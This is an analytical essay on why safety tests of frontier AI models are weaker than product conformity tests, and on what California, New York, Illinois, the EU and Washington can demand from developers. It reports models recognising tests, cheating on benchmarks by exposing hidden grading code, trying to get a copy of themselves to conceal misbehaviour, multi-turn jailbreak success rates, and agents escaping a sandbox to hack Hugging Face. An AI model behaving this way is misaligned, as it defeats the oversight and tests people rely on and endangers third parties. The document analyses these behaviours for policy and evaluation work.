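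The Gujarat trial avoids some of these problems because the researchers independently measured emissions at ordinary plants rather than waiting for a scandal. The 59% figure covers one pollutant in one set of heavily polluting industries, so it can't be applied to toys or medical devices. But the trial shows that a system can produce mostly false reports for years without a disaster exposing them. A low number of known scandals is therefore weak evidence that declarations are true, especially where the company chooses who tests its product and nobody repeats the measurements.

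## Why does a test of a frontier model show less than a test of a product?

Honest and complete records would have exposed several of these frauds, such as the extra boards in Celotex's fire test. For a frontier model, even such records can leave the main question unanswered, because product testing relies on assumptions that often fail for AI.

When a laboratory measures how hot a kettle's handle gets, it can make several assumptions without having to defend them. It assumes that the kettles in the shops are the same as the one it tests, and that a kettle doesn't run cooler while someone is measuring it. It also assumes that another laboratory using the same method would get nearly the same reading, that its thermometer is accurate, and that a hot handle can burn people.

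### The tested model and the released one

A customer uses a trained model together with the instructions, tools and filters around it, and the developer can change any of these overnight. Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, changed one of them within days of releasing Claude Fable 5 in June 2026. Understanding AI's *Anthropic’s Fable is the most locked-down public model we’ve ever seen* reports that the company had planned to secretly give worse answers to users who seemed to be developing frontier models. After an outcry, it announced the next day that these users would openly get a weaker model instead.

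That same day, the article's author asked Fable 5 "What is protein?", and the safety filter passed the question to a weaker model. By the time the article appeared, Fable 5 answered normally. A test of its biology knowledge on the first day would have partly measured another model, and a repeat later that week could have given quite different results under the same product name.

Developers also sell one model under several sets of safeguards. According to the blogger thezvi's *Fable and Mythos 5.2*, those two Anthropic products share an underlying model, but Mythos has more permissive safeguards, mainly in biology and cybersecurity. Even a single setting can make a large difference. Help Net Security's *Frontier AI models collapse under multi-turn AI attacks, Cisco finds* (2026) reports that Cisco, which sells security products, tried to talk 15 models into harmful answers over several messages.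 These attacks on xAI's Grok 4.1 Fast succeeded 88% of the time with its reasoning mode off, and roughly half as often with it on. Cisco's researchers found no mention of this kind of variation in any public benchmark or model documentation they reviewed.

Testers sometimes switch off a model's safeguards to find out what it could do for someone who got round them. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) concerns incidents in which Claude models being tested this way took unauthorised actions on real computer systems. The FDA would ask a device maker to justify such a difference between the item tested and the item sold. Here the difference is partly justified, because if a model without safeguards can't help anyone build a weapon, the released version almost certainly can't either. But if the test finds that the model can help, the developer's claim of safety depends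 on the safeguards, which the test left out.

Outside testers may also receive an early version of a model. thezvi notes that METR, a non-profit that measures what AI models can do, tested an early version of the model behind Mythos 5.2, and that this version was stronger at AI research than the released one. Testing the stronger version is the cautious way to measure capability, but it is less helpful for judging how the released model behaves, since further training can change a model's behavior without changing its abilities much.

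### Models that notice the test

A model can sometimes recognise a test from its contents. An email might come from an obviously invented company, or a password might be left exactly where a dishonest assistant would look. In September 2025, OpenAI, the developer of the GPT models, and Apollo Research, a firm that tests models for deception, reported that signs of test awareness had risen from 2% to 20.6% over one training run. A model can pick up this ability while learning something else, whereas Volkswagen's engineers had to write software to recognise an emissions test.

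A model can suspect a test without writing about it, or mention the possibility and then behave as it would have anyway. The 20.6% therefore doesn't show how often the model noticed it was being tested, or how often noticing changed its behavior.

Developers and their reviewers take the problem of test awareness seriously. METR (2026) reviewed Anthropic's report on the risk of sabotage by Claude Opus 4.6 and saw a risk that test awareness had weakened the results of Anthropic's alignment assessment, which examines whether the model behaves as its makers intend. METR also knew of some minor misbehaviour that the assessment had missed, and suspected there might be more. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026), published in August, lists among its limitations that test awareness may be more common than the company believes.

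OpenAI's *How we measure alignment* describes a study in which models that often reasoned about what a test was looking for respected warnings more often in real use than in comparable test cases. OpenAI thinks that a model's beliefs about the purpose of a test may help explain the gap. For example, a model that believes it is being tested for persistence might ignore a warning that it would respect in a customer's files.

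The same study found that models with better test scores still tended to behave better in real use. A buyer choosing between two models can therefore learn something useful from a test, even if both models detect that it is a test. But a developer who claims that its model ignores warnings less than once in a thousand times needs the rate in the test to match the rate in real use, and in this study the two differed.

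Test awareness also makes good results ambiguous. When METR evaluated OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol in June 2026, it saw the model cheat on tasks, and OpenAI shared incidents in which the model tried to get another copy of itself to conceal evidence of misbehaviour. METR (2026) found it somewhat reassuring that this behaviour was so easy to see, because OpenAI would then probably catch worse tendencies too. If a later model showed much less of it, METR could become more worried, since the model might have learned to avoid detection. Fewer failures in a product such as a kettle would simply be good news. METR thinks a traditional test before release can't establish whether such a model has improved or is hiding its misbehaviour, and that finding out would take deep access to the developer's internal systems.

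Developers can make tests harder for models to recognise. OpenAI takes real conversations, removes identifying details and has different models continue from the same point. When the task involves tools, a second model simulates what the tools would have returned. But inconsistencies can reveal the simulation, and OpenAI acknowledges that a setting that looked real to one generation of models may look artificial to the next. Such tests need rebuilding as models improve, which makes results harder to compare from year to year.

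### Three scores from one set of runs

METR's evaluation of GPT-5.6 Sol raised another difficulty. METR measures a model's "50% time horizon", which eWeek's *METR Test Finds OpenAI GPT-5.6 Sol’s Long-Task Score Hinges on Scoring Rules* (2026) explains as the time a person would need for the tasks that the model completes half the time. It isn't how long the model can run. A model with a two-hour horizon has an even chance of completing a job that would take a skilled programmer two hours.

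GPT-5.6 Sol cheated more often than any other public model METR had tested with the same basic set-up. In some tasks, it submitted interim work containing code that revealed the hidden tests METR would use to grade it. In another, it extracted hidden source code that gave the expected answer. The result depended almost entirely on how METR counted these attempts.

| How METR counted cheating attempts | Estimated time horizon | 95% confidence interval |
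|---|---|---|
| As failures, its usual rule | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Not at all | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| As successes | Over 270 hours | Beyond the range where METR trusts its tasks |

The highest estimate is at least 24 times the lowest. The middle interval extends to 11,400 hours, more than five years of full-time work, mainly because excluding the cheating attempts left no data for several of the long tasks that would have narrowed it.

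None of these ways of counting is clearly right. The usual rule counts cheating as failure, which makes sense for measuring honest work, but it understates a model's ability if the model could have done the task properly. METR didn't regard any of the three figures as a robust measurement. It still concluded that the model couldn't fully automate AI research, but it based this largely on other test scores that OpenAI had shared and on the general trend in AI capabilities.

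A model can find a way round the rules without appearing to cheat. Anthropic describes a test in which Claude Opus 4.5, handling a flight booking, found a loophole in the booking policy and produced a better solution for the customer than the test's designers had expected. The test therefore counted it as a failure, and an airline might well do the same.

Smaller choices in how a test is written can also change its results. METR believes that the wording of a task and the surrounding instructions can affect how often a model cheats. Anthropic has warned that scores can shift with the use of multiple-choice questions and the arrangement of the options, as Ryan reports in *Anthropic Warns AI Safety Scores Can Be Misleading*. Batalis (2026) shows why in *What Did We Actually Measure*, using a question about the capital of Laos. Plenty of people couldn't name it unprompted but would pick Vientiane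 from a list that also offered London, Paris and Rome.

A standard for AI could prescribe how to count cheating, and laboratories would then get more similar figures. But the figures would be similar because the laboratories had followed the same convention, which could still be a poor guide to what the model can do.

### Tests with faulty questions

A laboratory can check a thermometer against a reference thermometer, but most AI benchmarks have no such reference. Two of the best-known benchmarks turned out to contain many faulty tasks. Both test whether a model can fix or extend real software, and a program grades the answers.

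The first, SWE-bench Verified, was an attempt to repair an earlier benchmark. OpenAI had software engineers review 1,699 tasks, three to a task, and kept 500. OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) reports on a second review of 138 tasks that an OpenAI model had often failed. At least six engineers reviewed each task, and they found serious flaws in 59.4% of them. Most often, the grading program required details that the task never mentioned, such as a particular function name, so it rejected answers that worked.

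That makes about 82 faulty tasks, or 16% of the benchmark. A model that relied only on the task descriptions would therefore have had trouble scoring much above 84%, and the best score at the time was already 80.9%. But models could also use what they remembered of the public software projects that the tasks come from. OpenAI found that its own GPT-5.2, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 and Google's Gemini 3 Flash could each reproduce the original fix, or exact details of the problem, for certain tasks. GPT-5.2 solved 31 tasks that OpenAI considered almost impossible. For one of them, it needed a detail missing from the task description and recalled it from the project's release notes.

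OpenAI recommended that developers switch to the coding benchmark SWE-Bench Pro, but later withdrew the recommendation. OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* estimates that about 30% of the benchmark's 731 public tasks are broken. An automated review with a final human check found 200 broken tasks, and a panel of engineers found 249. The best score on the public tasks had risen from 23.3% to 80.3% in eight months. If only 70% of the tasks work properly, at least ten of those 80 percentage points came from broken ones. Some broken tasks had tests so incomplete that half-finished work could pass. Models may also have passed tasks by copying. According to The Decoder's *OpenAI finds roughly 30 percent of popular AI coding test is broken*, the benchmarking firm Artificial Analysis had already dropped SWE-Bench Pro because some models copied solutions from the projects'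 version histories.

These tests measure programming skill, but their errors matter for safety claims because OpenAI uses measurements of coding ability when it decides how dangerous a model might be. Programming is also unusually easy to grade, because graders can run the code. There is no obvious reason to expect fewer errors in a set of questions about pathogens, where a human or another model has to judge the answers.

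The harm from a test error depends on whether it raises or lowers the model's score. If a grader rejects correct answers, the model looks less capable than it is, so a developer could honestly report that a dangerous model had stayed below a danger threshold. Answers memorised in training make the model look more capable than it is. That wouldn't harm the public much in a test of dangerous skills, but in a test of safeguards it would exaggerate how well the model had learned to refuse hazardous requests. A benchmark can contain both kinds of error, and they may not cancel out.

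### Whether the test measures the harm

A test's score can measure the wrong thing even when every question in the test is sound. Researchers use the term construct validity for whether a score reflects the quality it is supposed to represent. It is a central theme of *Building strong safety evaluations*, a set of recommendations that Anthropic published on 13 November 2026.

Anthropic's main example is the refusal rate, the share of harmful requests that a model declines. A model that refused every question about suicide would get a perfect score, although someone in crisis needs a sympathetic answer and directions to human help. A filter that blocks "What is protein?" would also get an excellent score on a test that counted only refusals. A model that refused everything would likewise pass the invented criterion of refusing 95% of hazardous requests.

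Anthropic therefore wants developers to measure both harmful help and refusals of harmless requests. Anthropic's *What we look for in a wellbeing evaluation* asks the same of outside researchers who apply for its grants. The argument is right, even though a company that sells a chatbot prefers tests that don't reward refusals. Refusals also hurt users, such as a hospital pharmacist who can't get an answer about a safe dose.

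Anthropic also criticises the shortcut of asking each question only once. Business Standard recounts Anthropic's example of a romance scam, in which the user pretends to be helping a recently widowed relative find a financially secure partner. Each question looks innocent, and only the whole conversation reveals the plan to target vulnerable people. Anthropic has another AI model play the user and respond to whatever the tested model writes. The tested model fails if it gives an inappropriate answer at any point.

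This is closer to how people misuse chatbots, but it relies on AI models both to play the scammer and, usually, to grade the conversation. The model playing the scammer may be less inventive than a real scammer. Anthropic warns that AI graders can favour long answers or models from their own developer. A grader may also mark an answer as safe because it opens with a warning, even though harmful instructions follow. Anthropic advises checking such graders against human experts, but this is slow and expensive, so humans will probably check only a sample.

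In biology, even a good test may not measure the harm itself. Batalis points out that a model may spot errors that testers have inserted into published laboratory protocols, but this isn't direct evidence that it could help someone whose experiment had just failed. Making a weapon would also take physical work, such as growing and handling the organism. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks progress in AI, notes that existing tests arguably don't measure these physical obstacles. It concludes that the tests provide no strong evidence that a model could enable an amateur to make a bioweapon. Yet it thinks Anthropic was largely justified in introducing stricter safeguards, because the tests made the danger plausible and couldn't rule it out. Weak tests can therefore justify caution, but a developer can't use them to support a claim that its model is safe.

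### How many clean trials are enough?

Suppose that none of these problems applied. The test would still have to be large, because developers want to claim that serious failures are rare. Let p be the chance that the model gives a dangerous answer to a hazardous request. If the trials are independent, the chance of seeing no failures in n trials is (1 − p)ⁿ. To find the highest failure rate that is still reasonably compatible with a clean test, statisticians set this equal to 5%:

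(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05

Taking logarithms gives n × ln(1 − p) = ln 0.05, which is about −3. When p is small, ln(1 − p) is close to −p, so p ≈ 3/n. If the true rate were higher than 3/n, a clean test would happen less than one time in twenty.

A run of 400 requests without a failure therefore shows only that the failure rate is probably below 0.75%. If users sent the model a million hazardous requests a month, it could still give up to 7,500 dangerous answers. To support a claim of fewer than 1 failure in 10,000, the developer needs about 30,000 trials without a failure. If the model fails once, the upper bound on the failure rate rises from about 3/n to 4.7/n, where n is the number of trials, and the developer needs about 47,000 trials to make the same claim.

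A laboratory needs far fewer trials to test a kettle because it can measure how far each handle stays below the limit. If five handles all stay well below it, there is good physical reason to expect that the sixth will also pass. A model's refusal has no comparable margin, and a request that differs by only a few words may get a completely different answer.

The 3/n rule also assumes that the trials are independent and resemble the requests that the model will receive in use. A developer might produce 30,000 requests by having 300 experts write one each and using an AI model to rephrase each request 100 times. If the tested model responds the same way to every version of a request, the developer has effectively run only 300 trials, and the upper bound is 1%, a hundred times the 0.01% that 30,000 independent trials would give.

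A deeper problem is that some users search for failures. A model might give dangerous answers only when a request has one peculiar framing, which turns up by chance in 1 of every 100,000 requests. A test of 30,000 random requests has about a 74% chance of missing it. The developer could then report no failures and an upper bound of 1 in 10,000 on the failure rate, and for random requests that bound would be correct. But people who want a dangerous answer learn from each refusal and try something else. Once one of them finds the framing and posts it online, others can copy it, and the failure rate among people who want to do harm could approach 100%.

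One kind of test can predict the results of another poorly. According to Cisco, attacks on OpenAI's GPT-5.4 succeeded 2.74% of the time when they used a single message and nearly 25% of the time when attackers could continue over several messages. If every message had an independent 2.74% chance, it would take about ten messages to reach that rate. But Amazon's Nova 2 Lite did relatively badly against single messages, while attacks in longer conversations succeeded less often against it than against any other model tested, at 7.89%. Extra independent attempts can only help an attacker, so the two tests must have measured partly different things, and nobody could have calculated one result from the other.

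For this reason, developers also test safeguards by searching for failures. Anthropic pays outsiders who find ways round its filters. Its *Frontier Safety Roadmap Updates* (2026) reports that the company met its goal of building an internal method that is at least as good at finding ways round its chemical and biological weapons filters as all the participants in that programme together. Such a search is a more realistic test than 30,000 random requests, but it gives no upper bound on the failure rate. If the searchers find nothing, how reassuring that is depends on their skill, and Anthropic has said that it may face attackers more sophisticated than its earlier methods could simulate.

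### Where software is easier to test

Tests of AI models also have advantages over tests of products. Every copy of a model version is identical, so a tester doesn't have to account for variation between samples, as a tester of kettles does. A computer can also record every input and output. METR could calculate three time horizons only because it had a record of each run and could count the cheating differently each time.

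Tests of models are also cheap to repeat. Cisco sent roughly 30,000 single messages in its study, about 2,000 to each model, while no carmaker could crash that many cars. Outsiders can often repeat a developer's test without its help. In *Evaluating AI Progress on SWE-Bench Pro*, the Center for AI Safety, a non-profit, reports that it reproduced OpenAI's published results for GPT-5.4 and documents the set-up it used. In 2025, OpenAI and Anthropic each ran their own internal safety tests on the other's released models and published the results, which is rare among competing manufacturers of products such as kettles.

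Repeating a test catches false reporting and careless set-ups, but not flaws in the test itself. The Center for AI Safety reproduced OpenAI's figures on SWE-Bench Pro, but OpenAI later estimated that 30% of the benchmark's tasks were broken. Audits like OpenAI's are becoming easier because AI models can now check thousands of questions, graders and answers for flaws at a reasonable cost. Benchmarks from a few years ago probably had as many errors, but fewer people found them.

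Ordinary products share some of these problems. Makers of medical devices update the software after approval, and Volkswagen's cars behaved differently when they were being tested. Regulators have developed partial answers, such as measuring exhaust on the road. Since December 2022, American law has let the FDA approve certain changes to a device in advance. The maker describes the changes it plans, how it will test each one and what results it must get. Once the FDA approves the plan, the maker can update the device without a new application. A similar plan could work for updates to a frontier model, but the developer and the regulator would first have to agree on the required results, and no existing standard for testing AI sets any.

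## What do frontier developers claim to conform to, and what can authorities demand?

No standard sets a limit on dangerous capabilities, so frontier developers mostly claim to conform to rules they wrote themselves. Lawmakers in the EU and three American states have attached duties to those claims. The states can fine a developer that breaks its own rules or misleads people about them, but they generally receive only summaries of its tests. The European Commission can ask for the details and run its own tests on a model.

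### A yardstick the developer can rewrite

A developer sets out its rules in a safety framework, which typically names a few severe risks, such as help with biological weapons, and describes how capable a model must be before each risk becomes serious. The framework also lists the tests that should detect such a capability and the safeguards the company will then add. These rules count as specified requirements under ISO/IEC's definition, so a developer can carry out a first-party assessment against them. But a developer can loosen its own requirements when a new model would fail them, which a kettle maker can't do with the temperature limit in a standard.

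Anthropic's framework, the Responsible Scaling Policy, used to include a pledge to pause development if the company lacked adequate safeguards. Version 3.0, in force from 24 February 2026, dropped that pledge. Semafor reported in *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* (February 2026) that the company would no longer pause if it didn't have a significant lead over a competitor. The new version centers on published roadmaps of safety work and reports on risk.

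A serious argument for the change is that if one careful company stops while its rivals carry on, the most capable model will come from a less careful developer. Frameworks also need revising because tests go out of date. But outsiders valued the pledge because it was supposed to hold even when a company had a lot to lose by stopping, and a company has the most to lose when competitors are close.

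The revision affects what a claim of conformity means. Anthropic could truthfully say that a model from January and a model from March each complied with its framework, although the rules had changed in between. A reader therefore needs to know which version a claim refers to, as with editions of a standard. But the FDA decides which editions a device maker may cite, while nobody outside the company decides which version of a safety framework it may cite.

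People may also disagree about whether a developer followed the rules. Nolan (2026), in *OpenAI disputes watchdog's claim it violated California's new AI safety law*, reported such a dispute over the release of GPT-5.3-Codex. California's law requires large developers to follow their own frameworks, so the meaning of vague wording in a framework can become a legal question.

### What each authority can get

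The table separates what reaches an authority routinely from the test records behind it.

| Instrument | What the authority receives routinely | Can it get the test records? |
|---|---|---|
| California's SB 53 | Summaries of test results and risk assessments; incident reports | The law gives no specific right, but the attorney general can issue a subpoena |
| New York's RAISE Act, from January 2027 | Much the same, with faster incident reports | No specific right, but a new state office can add reporting rules |
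| Illinois's SB 315, with audits from January 2028 | Much the same, plus a redacted audit report | The auditor can see them, but the state has no specific right |
| EU AI Act and Code of Practice | From signatories of the Code, a full report on each model with some inputs and outputs | Yes, on request, and the Commission can run its own tests |
| Executive Order 14409 | Early access to some models, if the developer takes part | The government makes its own by testing the model |
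| White House Accord | Nothing it can enforce | No |

### California makes the framework binding

The California Legislature's *SB 53*, which became law in September 2025, covers models trained with more than 10²⁶ computing operations. Its heaviest duties fall on developers with annual revenue above $500 million, which must write, publish and comply with a framework for dealing with "catastrophic risk". This is roughly the risk that a model contributes to killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people, or to a billion dollars of damage, in a single incident.

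The law largely lets developers decide what their frameworks contain. They must describe their approach to incorporating national and international standards and industry best practice, but they don't have to adopt any. A developer that published its reasons for not using ISO/IEC 42001 would probably satisfy this duty. Developers must also describe their thresholds for dangerous capabilities, which the state doesn't set.

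A developer that violates its own framework breaks the law, much as a device maker becomes bound by a standard once it declares conformity to it. Unlike the device maker, the AI developer can amend the text, and it has 30 days after a material change to publish the new version with a justification. Read literally, this would let a company relax a rule on 1 March, release a model on 2 March that the old rule would have blocked, and tell the public on 31 March. Having to defend the change in public afterwards may be the strongest restraint the law offers.

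SB 53 also forbids developers from making materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk or how they manage it, and forbids large developers from making such statements about their compliance with their own frameworks. The law exempts statements that were made in good faith and were reasonable in the circumstances. Only the attorney general can sue, for up to $1 million per violation. The maximum penalty for one violation is less than 0.2% of a large developer's annual revenue, so the prospect of a public lawsuit probably deters developers more than the fine does.

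Large developers have to supply three kinds of document about their tests and failures:

- When they release a new model, they publish summaries of their assessments of catastrophic risk, the results, and how far third-party evaluators took part. A system card, the report that developers commonly publish with a model, can contain all of this.
- Every three months, or on another reasonable schedule that the developer chooses, they send the state's Office of Emergency Services a summary of any assessment of catastrophic risk from using their models internally.
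- They report a critical safety incident within 15 days of discovering it, with a short description. If people are in imminent danger, they must alert an appropriate authority within 24 hours.

None of these documents has to include test records. A developer can also redact what it publishes to protect trade secrets, cybersecurity, public safety or national security, and must keep the redacted material for five years. That duty covers only the redacted material, so SB 53 doesn't require the developer to keep a log of a failed test that never went into a document. A device maker, by contrast, must keep every record that shows conformity.

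*Trust but Verify* (Ziosi et al., 2026), a report from the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace, describes SB 53 as trusting companies to design their own safety practices while empowering government to verify their claims. The statute provides more clearly for the trust than for the verification. The state can compare a company's published documents with one another, and employees who work on these risks are legally protected if they take evidence of a violation to the attorney general. But SB 53 does not give the state a right like the FDA's to request the data behind a declaration at any time. The report acknowledges that California needs to strengthen its capacity for evaluation. Earlier proposals in the same session would have required third-party audits, according to *California is instituting new compliance obligations under the first AI safety act*, a summary by the law firm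 Steptoe.

California's Office of Emergency Services can designate a federal law or guidance document whose incident-reporting rules are at least as strict as the state's, much as a regulator recognizes a standard. A developer may then declare that it will follow the federal rules instead. It counts as complying with California's reporting rules to the extent that it meets the federal ones, and failing to meet them violates California law.

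### New York drops an audit and Illinois adds one

New York's RAISE Act takes effect on 1 January 2027. The governor signed its final version in March 2026, according to the law firm Wiley's alert *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* (2026). *New York Amends the RAISE Act*, by the law firm Morrison Foerster, finds that New York and California require identical frameworks and transparency reports.

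New York's version differs slightly from California's. The amending bill, the New York State Senate's *An Act to amend the general business law* (2026), requires developers to describe "in detail" how they handle each subject, a phrase missing from California's version. Developers must report incidents within 72 hours, and repeat violations can cost up to $3 million each. The bill also creates an office in the state's Department of Financial Services that can write further rules on reporting and publication. The office could, for instance, require developers to send in their frameworks or to provide information after an incident. It is uncertain whether it could demand full test records this way, but New York can at least ask for more information without passing another law.

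The December 2025 version of New York's RAISE Act would have given the state more from the start. Davis Wright Tremaine's *New York Enacts RAISE Act for AI Transparency Amid Federal Preemption Debate* (2025) listed an annual independent audit and a duty to show unredacted safety protocols to the attorney general and the state's homeland security agency. Neither duty is in the amending bill. The loss of the audit matters more, because an unredacted protocol describes the tests a company planned but not their results.

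The Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* (SB 315) requires large developers to hire an independent third party every year to audit their compliance. The requirement starts on 1 January 2028 or 90 days after a company first qualifies as a large developer, whichever is later. According to Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026), neither of the other two state laws requires independent audits.

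The auditor can see all materials reasonably necessary for the audit, including unredacted versions of what the developer published. If the developer's framework includes a commitment to test whether a model can help with biological weapons, an auditor could reasonably ask for the logs to confirm that the test took place. The developer may require the auditor to read the logs on the developer's premises and may forbid copying or note-taking. These precautions are understandable when the logs contain instructions for making a pathogen, but an auditor who has to compare two long sets of results from memory will miss things.

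The state sees less than the auditor. Within 30 days of receiving the audit report, the developer publishes a summary and a redacted copy, and sends the redacted copy to the attorney general and the state's emergency management agency. The law exempts any unredacted report or auditor's notes in the state's possession from freedom of information requests. Lawmakers evidently thought the state might obtain these papers, but the law doesn't entitle it to them.

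The auditor reports only on whether the developer substantially complied with the law, which includes following its own framework, and on the company's internal controls, so a developer with an undemanding framework could get an excellent report. The developer also chooses and pays the auditor, as polluting plants in Gujarat did under the old rules. Illinois bans financial interests between the two parties and payment that depends on the result. Unlike the Gujarat trial, it doesn't assign auditors at random or have anyone repeat their measurements.

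Illinois also requires developers to publish their risk assessment summaries in a machine-readable format to make claims about models easier to verify, according to Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI*. This would help researchers compare figures across many models, but it wouldn't add any figures that a developer left out.

OpenAI supports the three laws as the basis for a de facto national standard, according to MultiState's *State AI Safety Laws Expand as Illinois Adopts Third-Party Oversight*. A company has good reasons to prefer one set of rules to fifty, so OpenAI's support isn't evidence that the laws are weak. But California's legislature found that the major developers had already been publishing frameworks voluntarily, so much of what the laws require was already familiar to those developers.

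### The EU uses a code in place of standards

The AI Act imposes similar duties but gives the authority much stronger powers. Article 53 requires providers of general-purpose models to document a model's training, testing and evaluation results, and to give this documentation to the AI Office on request. Article 55 adds duties for models with "systemic risk". The Act presumes this risk once training has used more than 10²⁵ operations, a tenth of the American threshold. The provider must evaluate the model by state-of-the-art methods, including adversarial testing (red teaming). It must also assess and reduce the risks, report serious incidents and protect the model from theft.

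Until a harmonised standard is published, a provider can rely on a code of practice under Article 56 to demonstrate compliance. A provider that doesn't must show the Commission another adequate way of complying. The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice came out in July 2025. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google signed it, and Meta declined. A signatory that keeps to the Code may still have to prove that it meets the law, because the Code doesn't confer a presumption of conformity.

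Even the Code lets developers decide how much risk is acceptable. Each signatory defines its own risk tiers, mainly in terms of what a model can do, and explains why it considers the risk acceptable. But it must give the AI Office its unredacted framework, so an official who finds a tier too generous can read the developer's reasoning and question the tier.

The signatory also sends the AI Office a model report when it places a model on the EU market. The report describes the evaluations and their results and justifies the decision to release. For each relevant evaluation, it must include at least five random samples of the model's inputs and outputs, and the AI Office can ask for more. Of the instruments in the table, only the Code has developers routinely deliver raw test records.

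Five samples are likely to miss rare failures. In the invented example, the model failed to refuse 12 of 400 hazardous requests. A random sample of five transcripts has only about a 14% chance of containing any of those 12, while a sample of 100 has about a 97% chance. The five samples are still useful for checking what the questions were like and whether the grading was sensible, and an official who found them odd could request a larger set.

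The Code also calls for independent outside evaluators to test models for systemic risk, with two exceptions. A developer doesn't need outside evaluators if its model is similarly safe to, or safer than, one that has already gone through the process. The other exception applies if the developer searched early for a qualified evaluator, for example with a public call lasting 20 business days, and found none. In that case it must take the extra uncertainty into account. This second exception could become important, because few organisations can test whether a frontier model could help with biological weapons, and a developer has some influence over how attractive the work is to them.

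The Commission can request more than the Code provides. Under Article 91, it can ask for the documentation the Act requires and any additional information it needs to assess compliance, which is broad enough to include the complete logs of a test. If the information is insufficient, Article 92 lets the AI Office evaluate the model itself or appoint independent experts to do so. The AI Office can also evaluate a model to investigate systemic risk, in particular after an alert from the Commission's panel of scientific experts. For either purpose, it can request access through the model's programming interface or by other technical means, including source code.

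These powers cover all kinds of evidence, from a developer's summary to a repeat test by someone else. A company that refuses, or that supplies misleading information, risks a fine of up to 3% of its worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. For a company with a turnover of €20 billion, that would be up to €600 million, compared with $3 million for a repeat violation in New York or Illinois. The Commission could first use these powers on 2 August 2026. Using them well requires officials who know which logs to ask for and can spot what is missing from the reply.

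Some American lawmakers have considered relying on the European rules. A bill in the Illinois General Assembly would treat a developer with a safety protocol as complying if it either agreed to be bound by the safety requirements adopted under Article 56 of the EU AI Act or signed an agreement giving a federal agency access to its models for research and evaluation.

### What Washington asks for

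The federal government mostly makes requests. Executive Order 14409, from June 2026, concerns hacking ability. The Federation of American Scientists' *Towards Evidence-Based Frontier AI Safety* (2026) explains how the process works:

1. A small group of national security officials builds a classified benchmark for advanced cyber capabilities.
2. A model that reaches the classified threshold becomes a "covered frontier model". The director of the National Security Agency (NSA) makes the final decision.
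3. The government asks participating developers to make such a model available to it for up to 30 days before they first release it to "trusted partners", such as companies that run critical infrastructure.

Government testers can therefore produce their own records instead of relying on a developer's summary. But participation is voluntary, the benchmark covers only cyber capabilities, and outsiders can't judge a classified threshold. The Federation also objects that the NSA's director helps set the standard and then decides whether a model meets it. Conformity assessment normally separates these jobs, so that a certifier who finds a fault in a standard has no stake in defending it.

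The Federation proposes that government-funded research centres assess the evaluation standards. These centres already have secure facilities, and restrictions on their outside work mean that they don't depend on money from AI developers. The Federation concedes that this would take extra time and resources. Federal agencies would still make the final decision, but someone with the necessary expertise and clearance could at least catch mistakes. The Federation also wants published criteria for choosing trusted partners, because the order gives none.

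The White House Accord on Super Intelligence is weaker still. President Trump signed it on 29 September 2026 with the heads of Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI. It covers internal controls, an external auditor and a board committee, according to the Associated Press report *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to ‘self-police’ AI development* (September 2026). NDTV Profit reported that Trump called it "morally binding" but that it is not legally enforceable. An external auditor could be valuable if the companies give it enough access, but the Accord gives the government no legal right to the auditor's findings.

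A voluntary promise can have legal consequences. If a company tells customers that it follows the Accord but doesn't, a state could argue that it misled them. California is now making a similar argument about OpenAI's earlier statements on safety.

### California's case against OpenAI

The case arose from a test in July 2026, when OpenAI was evaluating the hacking ability of experimental models in an environment that was supposed to be isolated from the internet. AI agents running on these models escaped and broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. They used stolen credentials and a previously unknown software vulnerability, according to the Associated Press's *California Sues OpenAI, Seeking Court-Ordered Changes After the Hugging Face Hack* (2026). METR (August 2026) investigated independently and found that about 1,200 agents had been exchanging messages on an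 unsanctioned board and that about 700 of them joined the attack. They seemed to be trying mainly to understand how the test's scoring program worked.

California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, opened an investigation and served a subpoena on OpenAI at the start of October. His office's *Attorney General Bonta Serves Investigative Subpoena on OpenAI* (2026) presents this as part of a wider inquiry into cybersecurity incidents. Bonta sued OpenAI on 16 November. No court has ruled on the state's allegations, according to IBTimes UK's *California Sues OpenAI as 'Public Nuisance' Over Alleged Safety Failures*.

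In its *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief*, the California Attorney General's Office alleges that OpenAI deceived the public about how it tests. According to the complaint, the company assured the public that it monitored its models robustly, tested them in sandboxes strong enough to stop them from causing damage outside, and kept its experiments under strict control and constant oversight. The state alleges that OpenAI removed safeguards from experimental models, failed to follow its own internal policies, and ignored or missed signs that agents had escaped in the weeks before the attack. OpenAI says it learned of the attack only when Hugging Face told it, days later.

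These are claims about a process, and test records would help to settle them. Logs from the weeks before the attack might show agents contacting outside computers, as well as whether an alarm went off and whether anyone looked. OpenAI's assurances may have been honest but mistaken if the signs are obvious only in hindsight, but they would be much harder to defend if staff saw the warnings and carried on.

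The complaint's caption cites California's Unfair Competition Law and its public nuisance statute. It doesn't cite SB 53, and neither do press accounts of the two claims. The unfair competition claim could still rely on SB 53, because the Unfair Competition Law covers unlawful business practices as well as unfair and fraudulent ones. If the internal policies that OpenAI allegedly ignored were part of its published framework, ignoring them would also violate SB 53.

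SB 53 fits this incident poorly. Its ban on false statements concerns catastrophic risk, so the state would have to connect a claim about sandboxes to the possibility of mass casualties or a billion dollars of damage. It requires developers to report on new models when they release them, but the agents ran on experimental versions. Most of its definitions of a critical safety incident require death, injury or harm on a catastrophic scale. One covers a model that deceives its developer to get round monitoring, but only if the deception occurs outside a test designed to provoke it and shows a materially higher catastrophic risk. The break-in injured nobody and might not qualify under any of these definitions.

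The older laws don't have these conditions. Under the Unfair Competition Law, the state can object to ordinary misleading statements about safety. The nuisance claim doesn't require proof of a misleading statement, so OpenAI could lose the case even if the court accepts its assurances. For that claim, the state argues that OpenAI's testing endangers businesses, public institutions and internet users, and that this potential harm outweighs the social value of unsafe testing.

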